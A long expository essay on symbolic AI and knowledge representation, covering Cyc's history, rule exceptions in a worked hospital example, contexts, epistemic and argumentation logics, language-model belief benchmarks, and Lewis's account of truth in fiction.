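A specialised step can still be a good one. Ann's tree justifies the line "6 < 8" only by "arithmetic", and a nurse wouldn't want to see it proved from the axioms of arithmetic. A mixed derivation remains useful if each program is reliable and records the premises it used. But its readers have to trust over a thousand programs, while readers of the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples had to trust only one small checker and a short translation program.

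Cyc's shortcuts affect its negative answers more. When Cyc finds no argument for a conclusion, there may be none, or its shortcuts may have missed one. Tudor and colleagues add the practical drawback that Cyc needs computing power to run many reasoners, and also needs other programs to decide which of them to use.

### What became of Cyc

Lenat planned to write only part of Cyc's knowledge by hand. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a blog post with an excerpt from Liu's essay, recounts that he expected Cyc to eventually know enough to learn by reading and to carry out its own scientific experiments. Around 1990 he thought it would reach that point by 1995. In 2001 he predicted that Cyc would have 100 million statements by 2007, more than three times the number Liu counted for the whole project.

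Liu calls Cyc a failure that cost 200 million dollars and finds no evidence that it ever developed general intelligence. He partly blames the company's secrecy. That secrecy also limits his case, because outsiders can't show how well or badly Cyc reasons. But after four decades, Cyc's developers should have provided the evidence, and Cyc has no record on the public tests used to evaluate other AI systems.

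Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes Wolfram Alpha, gave a friendlier assessment in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023). He agreed with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world. He called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", but thought it had shown the need for methods beyond logic. Wolfram had spent his own career on a different way of encoding knowledge, and he never managed to use Cyc.

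Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was selling it, and that Lenat now considered its general knowledge more or less complete. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). Cyc was supposed to find suitable patients for clinical studies and show why each was chosen. Even after thirty years of work on common sense, each new application still required writing more statements. For this one, the developers had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface.

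Lenat died on 31 August 2023 (Erdem, 2023, *Douglas B. Lenat*). Cycorp continues under a new chief executive, Stephen Garrison, and on its website offers Cyc to businesses for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. In 2017 the company discontinued OpenCyc, a free version with part of the knowledge base, so independent researchers have little to test.

### One exception to the tetracycline rule

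A rule-based program is brittle if it works on the cases its developers had in mind but fails badly on others. The classic example is a medical program that diagnoses measles in a rusty car because the user reports reddish spots. Every rule may be right for human patients, but the program goes wrong because nobody wrote a rule requiring the patient to be human.

Exceptions cause the same kind of trouble. Afflictor's *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut* quotes the writer David Auerbach on the statement that cats have four legs. Some cats have lost a leg and a mutant might have five, so Cyc needed a more complicated rule. According to Auerbach, writing rules and their exceptions became a "snowballing programming burden".

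Medical rules also change after people have written them. Suppose Ann's hospital has extended the tetracycline rule to all drugs of the same family, which includes doxycycline. Its paediatricians later decide that young children may take doxycycline for up to 21 days. A developer has to add a condition to the main rule and write a new rule for the exception:

```
F3   tetracycline_family(doxycycline).
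R3   withhold(D, P) ← young_child(P) ∧ prescribed(P, D)
                      ∧ tetracycline_family(D) ∧ not exception(D, P).
R4   exception(doxycycline, P) ← course_days(P, doxycycline, N) ∧ N ≤ 21.
```

Here "not" means the program has no evidence of an exception. If Ann's doctor prescribes doxycycline for 14 days, R4 applies and R3 no longer withholds the drug.

If nobody adds R4, the program keeps withholding the drug, even if Ann has a dangerous infection that doxycycline would cure. Her age, her prescription and every step of the derivation are correct. A nurse who checks the facts will find no mistake, because the error is in a rule that used to be right. The hospital is more likely to notice the error if each rule includes the title and date of its source guideline, because a developer can then search for every rule that depends on a guideline when it changes.

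Adding R4 creates new questions. If the doctor forgets to enter the length of the course, the program has no evidence of an exception and withholds the drug, which may or may not be what the paediatricians want. If the doctor prescribes 21 days and then another 21, each course satisfies R4, but Ann takes the drug for six weeks. To prevent this, somebody has to write a rule that adds up consecutive courses and decide how long the gap between two courses must be for them to count as separate.

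A program built from the reasons for its rules, as Swartout proposed, could make some of these changes itself. If new evidence showed that short courses of doxycycline do not stain teeth, a developer could correct that fact and let the computer rewrite the rules, but would still have to decide what counts as a short course.

Neural networks need upkeep too. If most of a language model's training data predates the hospital's decision, the model may repeat the old advice, and a developer can't search its weights for the rule to correct. The hospital can put its current guideline in the model's instructions, but a person then has to keep those instructions up to date.

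### Letting programs write the rules

Defenders of symbolic AI would leave much of this work to programs. In inductive logic programming, the field to which the FOLD algorithms belong, a program learns rules from examples and background knowledge. In an example from Tudor and colleagues, the program is told that Tweety is a bird and flies, and first learns that all birds fly. When it then receives Pengu, a penguin that does not fly, it adds an exception:

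```
flies(X) ← bird(X) ∧ not abnormal(X).
abnormal(X) ← penguin(X).
```

R3 and R4 have the same structure, so a program like this might learn the doxycycline exception from old prescriptions. Suppose doctors approved courses of 7 and 14 days for young children but refused courses of 28 days. The program could learn that short courses are an exception, but any limit from 14 to 27 days would fit these records. To learn that the limit is 21 days, it would need more cases or the guideline itself. A learned rule can be as readable as a handwritten one, but it can only use recorded information, so the program couldn't learn this exception unless the records included the length of each course.

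Other programs search for rules on a larger scale. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), describe AlexNot, which contains no neural network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of puzzles that require working out a hidden rule from a few examples. AlexNot searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, and people can read the programs it finds. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle.

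Case and Danger compare this score with those of the top three entries in a 2025 contest. Those entries cost over 5,000 times as much to run. The comparison is uneven because they had to solve puzzles their developers could not see. The contest also limits hardware, so its entries do not represent the largest neural networks. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the winning neural network, the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. They conclude that symbolic methods deserve a larger role but don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI.

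Language models can also draft rules. Tudor and colleagues describe a chatbot that uses s(CASP) to choose its next topic. One handwritten rule lets it move between films that share an actor. A language model supplied another link, from a Batman film to *Titanic*, because the hero of each sacrifices himself for others. A far-fetched link would only make the conversation odd, but a hospital has to be more careful with a rule for children's antibiotics.

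Having a language model draft the statements saves writing, but somebody still has to review them. If a model drafted 30 million statements and an expert needed one minute for each, the review would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years, which is an eighth of the time Cyc took. A rule with exceptions would probably take longer than a minute. Reviewers also miss errors, as the capture-the-flag experiment showed, and a draft with "A ≤ 8" instead of "A < 8" looks reasonable.

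Language models make a large knowledge base much cheaper to build, but not necessarily trustworthy. PL-Guard, the 2026 system, uses a language model to translate policies into rules in advance. This use seems more manageable because a single policy might produce a few dozen rules, which experts can test thoroughly before anyone relies on them.

### Where a complete set of rules is possible

Coverage, the share of questions in a domain that a system can answer, is easiest to achieve where people have decided what the domain contains. The pharmacy at Ann's hospital has a complete list of the drugs it stocks because it orders them. A legislature sets the rates and thresholds of a tax, and the designers of a chip know every component in it. In Levesque and Brachman's terms, such knowledge leaves little unsaid, so an engine can often calculate an answer without considering what might be missing.

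Logic has worked well in such places. Tudor and colleagues mention a reasoner that engineers used to model the electronic systems of real aircraft, verify timing properties, and find gaps in the written requirements. Another program applies legal rules, including some that leave room for an official's discretion. The difficulty returns with discretion, since a tax office can calculate a rate exactly but may still have to judge whether an expense was reasonable.

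A logic solver also answered nearly 99% of Li and colleagues' legal questions correctly, but the rules for those questions already existed. Their lower bound on certified derivations also assumes the rules already exist. A hospital could not estimate from either result how many rules it would need for all the questions its staff might ask.

Outside such domains, neural networks cover much more than symbolic systems. MYCIN could advise on infections after years of work on its rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a general-purpose model, connected a pregnant woman's symptoms with pre-eclampsia and can also complete sentences about state capitals. It learned this range of knowledge from its training text. People rarely write that barns have no heads, but they assume it when they write, so a network can learn much of the knowledge that Cyc's developers had to state explicitly.

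Lenat and Marcus argued that this knowledge was unreliable. In their 2023 example, ChatGPT answered that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Language models have improved much since, so the example is weak evidence about current ones. But a model can answer nearly any question, and a wrong answer may still look just like a right one.

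They suggested using each kind of system to check the other. A language model's claim is suspect if no logical argument supports it, and so is a logic engine's conclusion if it hardly ever appears in human writing. The first check works only where the knowledge base has good coverage. If a model warned against a drug that nobody had added to the hospital's rules, the engine would find no argument for the warning, even if the warning was sound. The second check could catch the measles diagnosis, since people rarely write about cars with measles.

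## Representing what different people believe

A large knowledge base contains statements from many people, who sometimes disagree. Suppose the nurse on Ann's ward believes that Ann is nine, while the doctor believes, correctly, that she is six. The hospital's program should keep track of both beliefs, because the nurse hands out the drugs and could harm Ann by acting on the wrong age.

### Two ages in one knowledge base

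The simplest approach is to store both ages as facts:

```
F1   age(ann, 6).      from the doctor
F4   age(ann, 9).      from the nurse
```

An engine that handles only facts and rules like R1 and R2 would not detect the conflict. It would answer yes to both "Is Ann six?" and "Is Ann nine?" and would withhold tetracycline because of F1.

Full classical logic can also express that nobody has two ages, which makes F1 and F4 contradict each other. From a contradiction, classical logic can derive anything at all, including a false statement about another patient:

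```
1.  6 = 9                                       from F1, F4 and "nobody has two ages"
2.  6 = 9, or Bob is allergic to penicillin     from 1, since "A or B" is true if A is
3.  6 ≠ 9                                       arithmetic
4.  Bob is allergic to penicillin               from 2 and 3
```

Every step is valid, but soundness guarantees a true conclusion only when all the premises are true, and these premises cannot all be true. One disagreement about Ann therefore makes the program's answers about every patient useless. Paraconsistent logics block this derivation by giving up one of the rules it uses, but the knowledge base would still contain both F1 and F4 without recording who believes which.

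In first-order logic, predicates apply to things such as patients and drugs, not to statements such as `age(ann, 9)`, so a developer can't write `believes(nurse, age(ann, 9))`. The developer can give the statement a name instead, but the engine then has only the name to work with and can't infer that the nurse must also believe Ann is over eight.

### Belief as truth in every possible world

In 1962, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed a way to represent beliefs that became the basis of epistemic logic. It uses possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A person believes a statement if it is true in every world compatible with what that person believes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* explains.

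Suppose only Ann's age and her prescription matter, and the nurse has not yet looked at the prescription:

| World | Ann's age | Tetracycline prescribed | Possible for the nurse | Possible for the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (the real one) | 6 | yes | no | yes |
| w2 | 6 | no | no | no |
| w3 | 9 | yes | yes | no |
| w4 | 9 | no | yes | no |

Ann is nine in both of the nurse's worlds and six in the doctor's only world, so both of these formulas are true:

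```
B_nurse  age(ann, 9)
B_doctor age(ann, 6)
```

The two formulas don't contradict each other, because neither is about Ann's real age. The nurse has no belief about the prescription, since it exists in one of her worlds but not in the other. Knowledge has its own operator, K, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the principle that what someone knows is true (K A → A). The nurse can therefore believe that Ann is nine, but she can't know it.

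Under this definition, a person believes everything that follows from their beliefs. If some premises are true in every world the person considers possible, any conclusion that follows from them is also true in those worlds, so the person believes it too. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. It implies that the nurse believes the theorem with the 200-terabyte proof, because a logical truth holds in every world.

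Omniscience would also stop the program from explaining an ordinary mistake. Suppose the doctor knows Ann's age and the guideline but prescribes tetracycline because she didn't connect the two. In epistemic logic, she already believes that the hospital should withhold the drug. The problem is worse if the nurse reads "9" on Ann's wristband and "6" in her notes and believes both. No world fits both ages, so the nurse has no worlds in which a statement could be false, and she counts as believing everything.

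Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, compare four repairs. In the doctor's case, they would work like this:

- **The syntactic approach** lists the sentences she believes, and "withhold tetracycline from Ann" is not on the list.
- **Awareness** requires her to have a statement in mind as well as its being true in all her worlds.
- **Algorithmic knowledge** credits her only with what a particular procedure can work out, such as one that applies a single rule.
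- **Impossible worlds** add worlds that break the laws of logic. In one of them, Ann is six and the guideline applies, but the hospital should not withhold the drug.

Halpern and Pucella show that the four approaches can describe the same states of belief in some settings but not in others, especially when probabilities are involved. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's answers to the problem of logical omniscience fail. He finds that Cresswell's answer can avoid some of its bad consequences, but that it then models knowledge as a collection of sentences, which supporters of possible worlds often criticise.

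All these repairs need more information about the doctor than hospital records usually contain, such as what she has in mind or how far she reasons.

### Contexts and the rules between them

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted programs that could cope with situations their developers had left out. *Context in Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program that could write a prescription without considering that the patient was dangerously dehydrated. Adding a consideration like this looks like a small change but can force developers to redesign part of a program. McCarthy's solution was to let a program reason about the assumptions behind its statements.

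In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, from 1993, he treats each context as an object that formulas can mention. The formula ist(c, p) means that statement p is true in context c:

```
ist(nurse_view,  age(ann, 9))
ist(doctor_view, age(ann, 6))
```

An engine can now reason inside one context at a time. If the nurse's context contains a contradiction, the damage stays there.

Contexts would be of little use if nothing could pass between them. McCarthy and Buvac (1997), in *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, describe lifting formulas, which relate what is true in one context to what is true in another. The hospital might have these:

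```
L1   ist(guideline, p)             →  ist(doctor_view, p)
L2   ist(baby_clinic, age(P, M))   →  ist(ward, age(P, M ÷ 12, rounded down))
```

L1 makes the whole guideline available in the doctor's context, so the engine can use R1 and R2 there. As before, it derives that the hospital should withhold tetracycline from Ann, but the derivation now also shows whose view that conclusion represents. The same search in the nurse's context finds no reason to withhold the drug. The program could compare the two and warn the doctor that the nurse has the wrong age.

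L2 is necessary because the baby clinic records ages in months. Ann's age is 74 in the clinic's record and becomes 6 on the ward. If a developer copied the number unchanged, the program would treat her as an elderly woman and would not withhold tetracycline on account of her age.

L1 also brings back a form of omniscience, because it assumes that the doctor has read and accepted the guideline, and the engine then derives every consequence inside her context. But a developer can leave L1 out, or lift only the rules that the doctor has used before. Epistemic logic allows this choice only with one of its repairs.

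R. V. Guha, who worked with McCarthy, helped develop contexts for Cyc, which now has about 10,000 named contexts. Lenat and Marcus give the example of Canadian professional hockey, which is a special case of five broader contexts, including Canadian sports, hockey and the world since 1900. A context's assumptions apply to everything in it, so a statement in the context for 2023 doesn't have to repeat the year. Cyc also has functions that combine existing contexts, so its developers don't have to name every combination.

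According to Lenat and Marcus, one of the most important questions for Cyc's rules about contexts is where a conclusion holds when its premises come from different contexts. If P is true in one context and "P implies Q" is true in another, Q is not automatically true in either. For example, we can't combine the doctor's belief that Ann is six with a rule from another hospital's guideline to work out what either the doctor or that hospital would conclude.

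Some of Cyc's contexts hold what a person or group believes. Lenat and Marcus explain that these beliefs are generally false in a broader context, since otherwise they wouldn't need a separate one. On Ann's ward, the nurse's belief would get its own context and the doctor's would count as true, but only after somebody had decided that the doctor was right.

### Arguments and the values behind them

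People can also agree on every fact about Ann and still disagree about what to do. Suppose she has a serious infection that tetracycline would cure:

- **A.** Give her tetracycline, because it will cure the infection.
- **B.** Withhold it, because it will stain her teeth.

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to deal with such conflicts without considering what the arguments are about. An argumentation framework consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which attack which. A and B recommend opposite actions, so each attacks the other.

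Dung defined several ways of deciding which arguments to accept. Grounded semantics accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects the arguments that these attack, accepts any argument whose attackers are now all rejected, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Preferred semantics selects sets of arguments that do not attack one another and that counterattack every attacker, and makes each set as large as possible.

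According to *Value-based Argumentation*, grounded semantics accepts neither argument in a dilemma like this one, while preferred semantics allows either but gives no reason to choose between them.

A third argument can settle the matter:

- **C.** Ann's mother would accept stained teeth, and her wishes should count.

```
A  ◄──►  B  ◄──  C
```

C attacks B, and nothing attacks C. Grounded semantics therefore accepts C, rejects B, and then accepts A. Preferred semantics gives the same result, because no set containing B can defend it against C. Under both semantics, the conclusion is that the hospital should give Ann the drug.

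But this calculation assumes that the mother's wishes outweigh the harm to Ann's teeth, and some people would disagree. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003) adds the values that the arguments promote. The framework consists of the arguments, the attacks, a set of values, a function that gives each argument a value, and a set of audiences, each of which ranks the values in its own order. An attack succeeds for an audience unless that audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's.

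Let A promote cure, B safety and C choice. There are six possible rankings:

| Ranking of values | Attacks that succeed | Accepted arguments | Tetracycline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety first, the others in either order | B on A | B, C | withhold |
| Cure > safety > choice | A on B | A, C | give |
| Cure > choice > safety, or choice > cure > safety | A on B, C on B | A, C | give |
| Choice > safety > cure | B on A, C on B | A, C | give |

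Only people who put safety first would withhold the drug. Those in the last row care more about Ann's teeth than about the cure, but they care even more about her mother's wishes, and C removes the objection to A. Every audience accepts C. If the staff disagree, the hospital can use the table to find out whether the disagreement is about values.

According to Frolov's *On the Bench-Capon Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, the method's main advantage is that each audience has exactly one preferred set of arguments, as long as no cycle of attacks consists of arguments with the same value. A and B attack each other but promote different values, so the condition holds here.

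The disagreement about Ann's age doesn't meet the condition. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience ranks highest, because denying a fact is wishful thinking. "Ann is six" and "Ann is nine" attack each other, and both promote fact, so the hospital can't choose between them by ranking values and has to look at her birth certificate.

Ranking values also ignores how much is at stake. Someone who puts safety above cure would withhold the drug for both a sore throat and a fatal infection, unless a developer writes separate arguments for the two cases or gives them different values. People also have to supply the arguments and decide which ones attack each other before the program can calculate anything.

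### The patient in bed 4

In ordinary logic, if two names refer to the same thing, we can always replace one with the other. Inside a belief, this can turn a true statement into a false one. Suppose Ann has just moved to bed 4, but the doctor thinks that a sixteen-year-old is still there:

```
B_doctor age(ann, 6)                  true
ann = patient_in_bed_4                true
B_doctor age(patient_in_bed_4, 6)     false
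```

If the program made this replacement, it would report that the doctor knows there is a young child in bed 4, even though she might order tetracycline for that bed.

Epistemic logic can prevent the mistake by letting "the patient in bed 4" refer to different people in different worlds. In the real world it refers to Ann, but in the worlds that fit the doctor's beliefs it refers to the sixteen-year-old. The engine may replace one name with the other inside the doctor's beliefs only if the doctor believes that they refer to the same person.

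Sometimes, however, we want to make the replacement. A nurse standing beside bed 4 may ask what the doctor believes about the girl in front of her. That question needs a different formula:

```
∃x ( x = patient_in_bed_4  ∧  B_doctor age(x, 6) )
```

This formula means that there is someone in bed 4 whom the doctor believes to be six, which is true. The English sentence "The doctor believes that the patient in bed 4 is six" can have either meaning, so a language model that translates it into logic has to pick one.

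### When people divide the world differently

The nurse and the doctor disagree about Ann's age, but they mean the same thing by "age". Two hospitals, however, might both use the symbol `young_child`, one for patients under eight and the other for patients under twelve. Contexts can handle this difference in meaning, because McCarthy and Buvac allow a term to have a different value in each context. A lifting rule can then pass on the patient's age and let each hospital apply its own limit.

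Belief systems that share few concepts are much harder to relate. For example, European doctors practised humoral medicine for many centuries, explaining illness as an imbalance of four bodily fluids. A humoral physician might say that Ann has too much yellow bile, which is hot and dry. Modern medicine has no equivalent category. Some patients with this diagnosis would have had an infection, others a liver disease, and others no illness that a modern doctor would recognise.

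A developer could translate the diagnosis as "fever". The program could then compare it with Ann's temperature, but the translation omits the physician's reason for the treatment, which was to restore the balance of the fluids. The translation also makes him look like a modern doctor who is bad at diagnosing infections. The developer could instead give him a context with his own terms and no lifting rules. The program would then represent his reasoning accurately but could not identify where he and the modern doctor disagree.

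A compromise is to share only terms that both sides would accept, such as "hot skin" and "gave the patient a cooling drink". Somebody has to choose those terms, and the choice affects which disagreements the program can express. For example, defining "cured" to mean that the bacteria are gone settles the dispute against the humoral physician in advance.

A shared vocabulary saves work when there are many belief systems. Translating directly between ten systems takes 90 sets of rules, one for each direction between each pair. Translating through a shared vocabulary takes only 20. Cyc uses its own vocabulary this way, and Lenat and Marcus explain that its developers match the structure of an outside database to Cyc's terms before Cyc looks anything up there. But any distinction missing from the shared vocabulary is lost in translation.

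Epistemic logic also requires someone to choose which statements can be true or false in a possible world. The table of Ann's ages, for example, has no column for yellow bile, so it cannot represent beliefs about yellow bile.

### Do language models keep belief and fact apart?

A logic engine checks the nurse's context to decide whether the nurse believes that Ann is nine, and Ann's real age makes no difference. In language models, the truth of a belief can affect whether the model attributes it to the person who holds it.

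Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a test of this called KaBLE. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from 500 true statements and 500 false ones. In one task, a user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. In 2025 the researchers published results for 24 models, which Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises. "Newer" models are GPT-4o, from May 2024, and those released after it:

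| Measure | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop when the user's own belief is false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop when another person's belief is false | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The models often corrected the user instead of answering the question. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). If he tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains and then asks what fraction he believes they use, it explains that the idea is a myth.

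*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that newer models recognised another person's false belief 95% of the time but the user's own only 62.6% of the time. Both cases have the same logical structure, so the lower figure does not show that the models could not represent a false belief. The models more likely treated "Do I believe that X?" as a request to check X.

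In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten models with publicly available weights. For "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", the models acknowledged 48.3% of false beliefs on average. This rose to 80.7% when the researchers told the models that their job was not to check facts, and fell to 37.2% when they told them to check facts. The models therefore had much of the necessary ability but were often doing the wrong task. Even when told not to check facts, they acknowledged true beliefs more often than false ones, at 94.5%.

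The individual models differed greatly. With "believe" and no special instruction, Google's Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs, while Alibaba's newer Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B acknowledged only 33%. The instruction raised Qwen's score to 96%. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, so their figures can't show how common the problem is among the systems most people use.

Correcting a user is often helpful. If a nurse writes "I believe Ann is nine" and is wrong, she needs to be told. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, suggests that a model should first register the belief and then check whether it is true.

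Models can also make the opposite mistake and adopt a false belief. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) gave 18 fairly small models false statements in 19 kinds of wording. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive, while reports such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" were among the least. The models thus distinguished a reported belief from a fact to some extent, but no explicit rule determined when they would accept a reported belief as fact.

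### Beliefs about beliefs

Suppose the nurse and the doctor read Ann's chart together at eight o'clock, and it gives her age as nine. At nine o'clock, the doctor phones Ann's mother and learns that she is six. The nurse overhears the call, but the doctor doesn't notice her. Both now believe that Ann is six, but they have different beliefs about each other:

```
B_nurse  B_doctor age(ann, 6)      the nurse heard the doctor find out
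B_doctor B_nurse  age(ann, 9)      the doctor thinks the nurse knows only the chart
```

These formulas are easy to write but harder to keep up to date, because the program must record who noticed each event and who noticed them noticing. The number of possible beliefs also grows quickly. With ten people on a ward, there are 10 × 9 × 9 × 9 = 7,290 chains of the form "W thinks X thinks Y thinks Z believes", even excluding those where the same person appears twice in a row.

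Language models have become much better at simpler questions about what different people believe. The blog post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a 2026 rerun of part of FANToM, a test about conversations in which some people miss what others say. A model gets credit for a conversation only if it answers every version of the question correctly. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 in the rerun, and people scored 87.5. The gap between GPT-5.5 and people may be smaller than it looks, since at least one answer marked wrong was reasonable. In that conversation, a speaker had greeted a woman by someone else's name, and the model inferred that he had mistaken her for that person.

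*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tests overstate how deeply a model has to reason. It counts the separate events needed to answer a question and calls this number the question's effective order. In Ann's case, the phone call alone settles what the nurse believes and what she thinks the doctor believes, so the question about the nurse has an effective order of one. The question about the doctor also mentions two people, but its effective order is two, because the doctor's own belief comes from the phone call and the doctor's belief about the nurse comes from the chart. In an older test called Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 questions with four levels of belief needed four separate events.

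Their own test has 1,000 questions in which every level needs a separate event. Four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% correct on the one-level questions but only 20.0% on the four-level ones. People answered only about 9% of the four- and five-level questions correctly, though they heard or read only three stories and could not go back to them. When the researchers let the models reason at length before answering, their average at four levels rose to 60.5%.

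You and colleagues then combined the models with a small symbolic program. A model turns the story into a list of records, each giving an event, who learned of it, and who knew that those people had learned of it. To answer the question about the doctor, the program searches backwards from the end of the list for the first record it finds that supports "the doctor believes". It then starts from the end again and does the same for "the doctor believes that the nurse believes". It takes the answer from the second search and prints the records it used.

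With extended reasoning switched on, this combination scored 83.2% at four levels and 85.8% at five, compared with 60.5% and 57.9% for the models alone. The researchers designed the test and the program around the same kind of record, which may have helped. The advantage was smaller on Hi-ToM, which other researchers built. There the combination averaged 84.9%, against 73.3% for an ordinary chain of thought, both without extended reasoning.

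The remaining errors came mostly from reading the story. On 90 questions, the program answered 73.1% correctly when it used records the models had written and 100% when the records were correct. If a model left out that the nurse had overheard the phone call, the program would conclude that she still thinks Ann is nine.

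## Representing fiction, hypotheses and degrees of truth

The nurse and the doctor disagreed about a real girl. A knowledge base may also hold stories, guesses and claims that are only roughly true, and it is tempting to rank them all by their "degree of realism". That phrase can mean three separate things:

| What varies | In Ann's case | Usual representation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a claim is about the actual world, a hypothesis or a story | Ann may be an invented patient in a training case | Contexts or alternative worlds |
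| How far a vague claim is true | At six she is fairly young, and at three she was younger still | Fuzzy values |
| How confident someone is in a claim | Her handwritten record may give her age as 6 or 16 | Probabilities |

Whether a patient is real, how certain a claim about them is, and the degree to which that claim is true vary independently. The age of an invented patient can be completely certain, because whoever wrote the case chose it. A doctor can be certain that a real girl of eleven is only slightly young. If the program gave Ann a single realism score of 0.5, a nurse could not tell whether she was half grown up, possibly sixteen or made up.

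### Which facts a story inherits

Suppose the hospital trains its nurses with an invented patient called Ann and stores her record in the same system as everyone else's. The program will count her as a patient on the ward unless her record has its own context. Cyc uses such contexts. Lenat and Marcus report that it can name several Jedi in its Star Wars context and answer that there are none in its real-world context, without a contradiction.

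But writers leave out most of what is true in their stories. The training case gives Ann's age and prescription but doesn't state that she has teeth or that tetracycline could stain them. The program has to take such facts from the real world, and somebody has to decide which ones.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed an answer in his 1978 paper "Truth in Fiction". He started with all the possible worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. In his first version, a claim is true in the story if it is true in the ones most like our world. His second version instead uses the ones most like the world as the author's community generally believed it to be.

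The two versions can give different answers. In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Sherlock Holmes concludes that a snake climbed a rope to reach its victim. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) repeats the objection that the snake was a Russell's viper, which cannot climb ropes. If real zoology holds in the story, Holmes was wrong, and Lewis pointed out that Conan Doyle never quite confirms that he was right. If the beliefs of Victorian readers hold instead, and they thought vipers could climb ropes, Holmes may have solved the case.

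Training cases raise the same question. Suppose an instructor wrote a case in which Ann has a 14-day prescription for doxycycline, and the hospital's paediatricians later allowed short courses for young children. A trainee should withhold the drug under the old guideline but give it under the current one. A developer must choose which guideline applies to the case before the program can mark the trainee's answer.

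A developer might try a default rule by which everything true in reality is also true in the case, unless the case contradicts it:

```
ist(case, p)  ←  ist(real_world, p)  ∧  not ist(case, ¬p)
```

This rule catches only direct contradictions. If Bob is really in bed 4 and the case puts Ann there, nothing in the case directly contradicts Bob being in bed 4, so the program puts two children in one bed. Lewis's method would compare worlds in which Bob is elsewhere with worlds in which the children share the bed, but a program can't do that until someone has defined which differences matter most.

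What is true in a story can also depend on other stories. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, gives the example of a dragon called Scrulch, who may breathe fire because dragons in other stories do, even if his own story never mentions it.

### Stories that contradict themselves

Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Like Ann's two ages, this contradiction would make every claim true in the Holmes stories under classical logic. Lewis avoided this by dividing an inconsistent story into consistent fragments. He first suggested that a claim is true in the story only if it is true in every fragment, but then neither claim about the wound's location counts as true, although Conan Doyle states both.

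In 1983 Lewis preferred to count a claim as true if it is true in at least one fragment. It is then true that Watson's wound is in his shoulder, and true that it is in his leg, but not true that he has wounds in both places, because he has only one wound in each fragment. A reader therefore can't always combine two true claims about the story with "and".

An inference engine could follow this method by combining premises only if they come from the same fragment. Suppose the training case gives Ann's age as six on the first page and nine on the last. The engine would conclude that tetracycline should be withheld in the fragment where she is six, but not in the one where she is nine. Under Lewis's first method, it could conclude only what holds at both ages, such as that she is under ten, and neither method can determine which age the instructor meant to type.

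Stories can also contain stories. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts that he is "duke of every blasted thing". In the song Dave is lying, and only in his boasts is he a duke. A training case might likewise include a mother who makes up an allergy:

```
ist(case, ist(mothers_account, allergic(ann, tetracycline)))
```

The formula keeps the allergy out of Ann's invented medical history, but the person who formalises the case must notice that the mother is lying. Lewis had no explanation of how pretending to pretend differs from pretending.

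### Names that refer to nothing

In standard first-order logic, every name refers to something. From `patient(ann)`, an engine can derive that at least one patient exists, even if an instructor invented Ann. The statement that Ann does not exist, ¬∃x (x = ann), is a contradiction.

Lewis treated "Holmes is a detective" as short for "In the Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective". The name then refers to someone in the worlds of the stories, and nobody in our world needs to have that name. The philosopher Saul Kripke held that a fictional thing such as a unicorn exists in no possible world. Lewis knew he had to answer this objection, according to the University of Manchester's *letter of the month october 2018* (2018). *The Truth about Sherlock Holmes* (Haraldsen, 2017) defends the view that fictional characters are possible people.

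Some sentences mix the story with reality. Satık argues in *Metafiction* that Lewis's account fails for sentences such as "Holmes knows he does not actually exist". A hospital could run into a plainer example: "Trainees have treated Ann more often than any real patient". This may be true in reality, but it isn't true in the training case, where Ann has only just arrived. The simplest solution is to give the case file its own name. The file exists, so the program can count how often trainees have opened it without implying that there is a girl called Ann.

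### One program with several worlds

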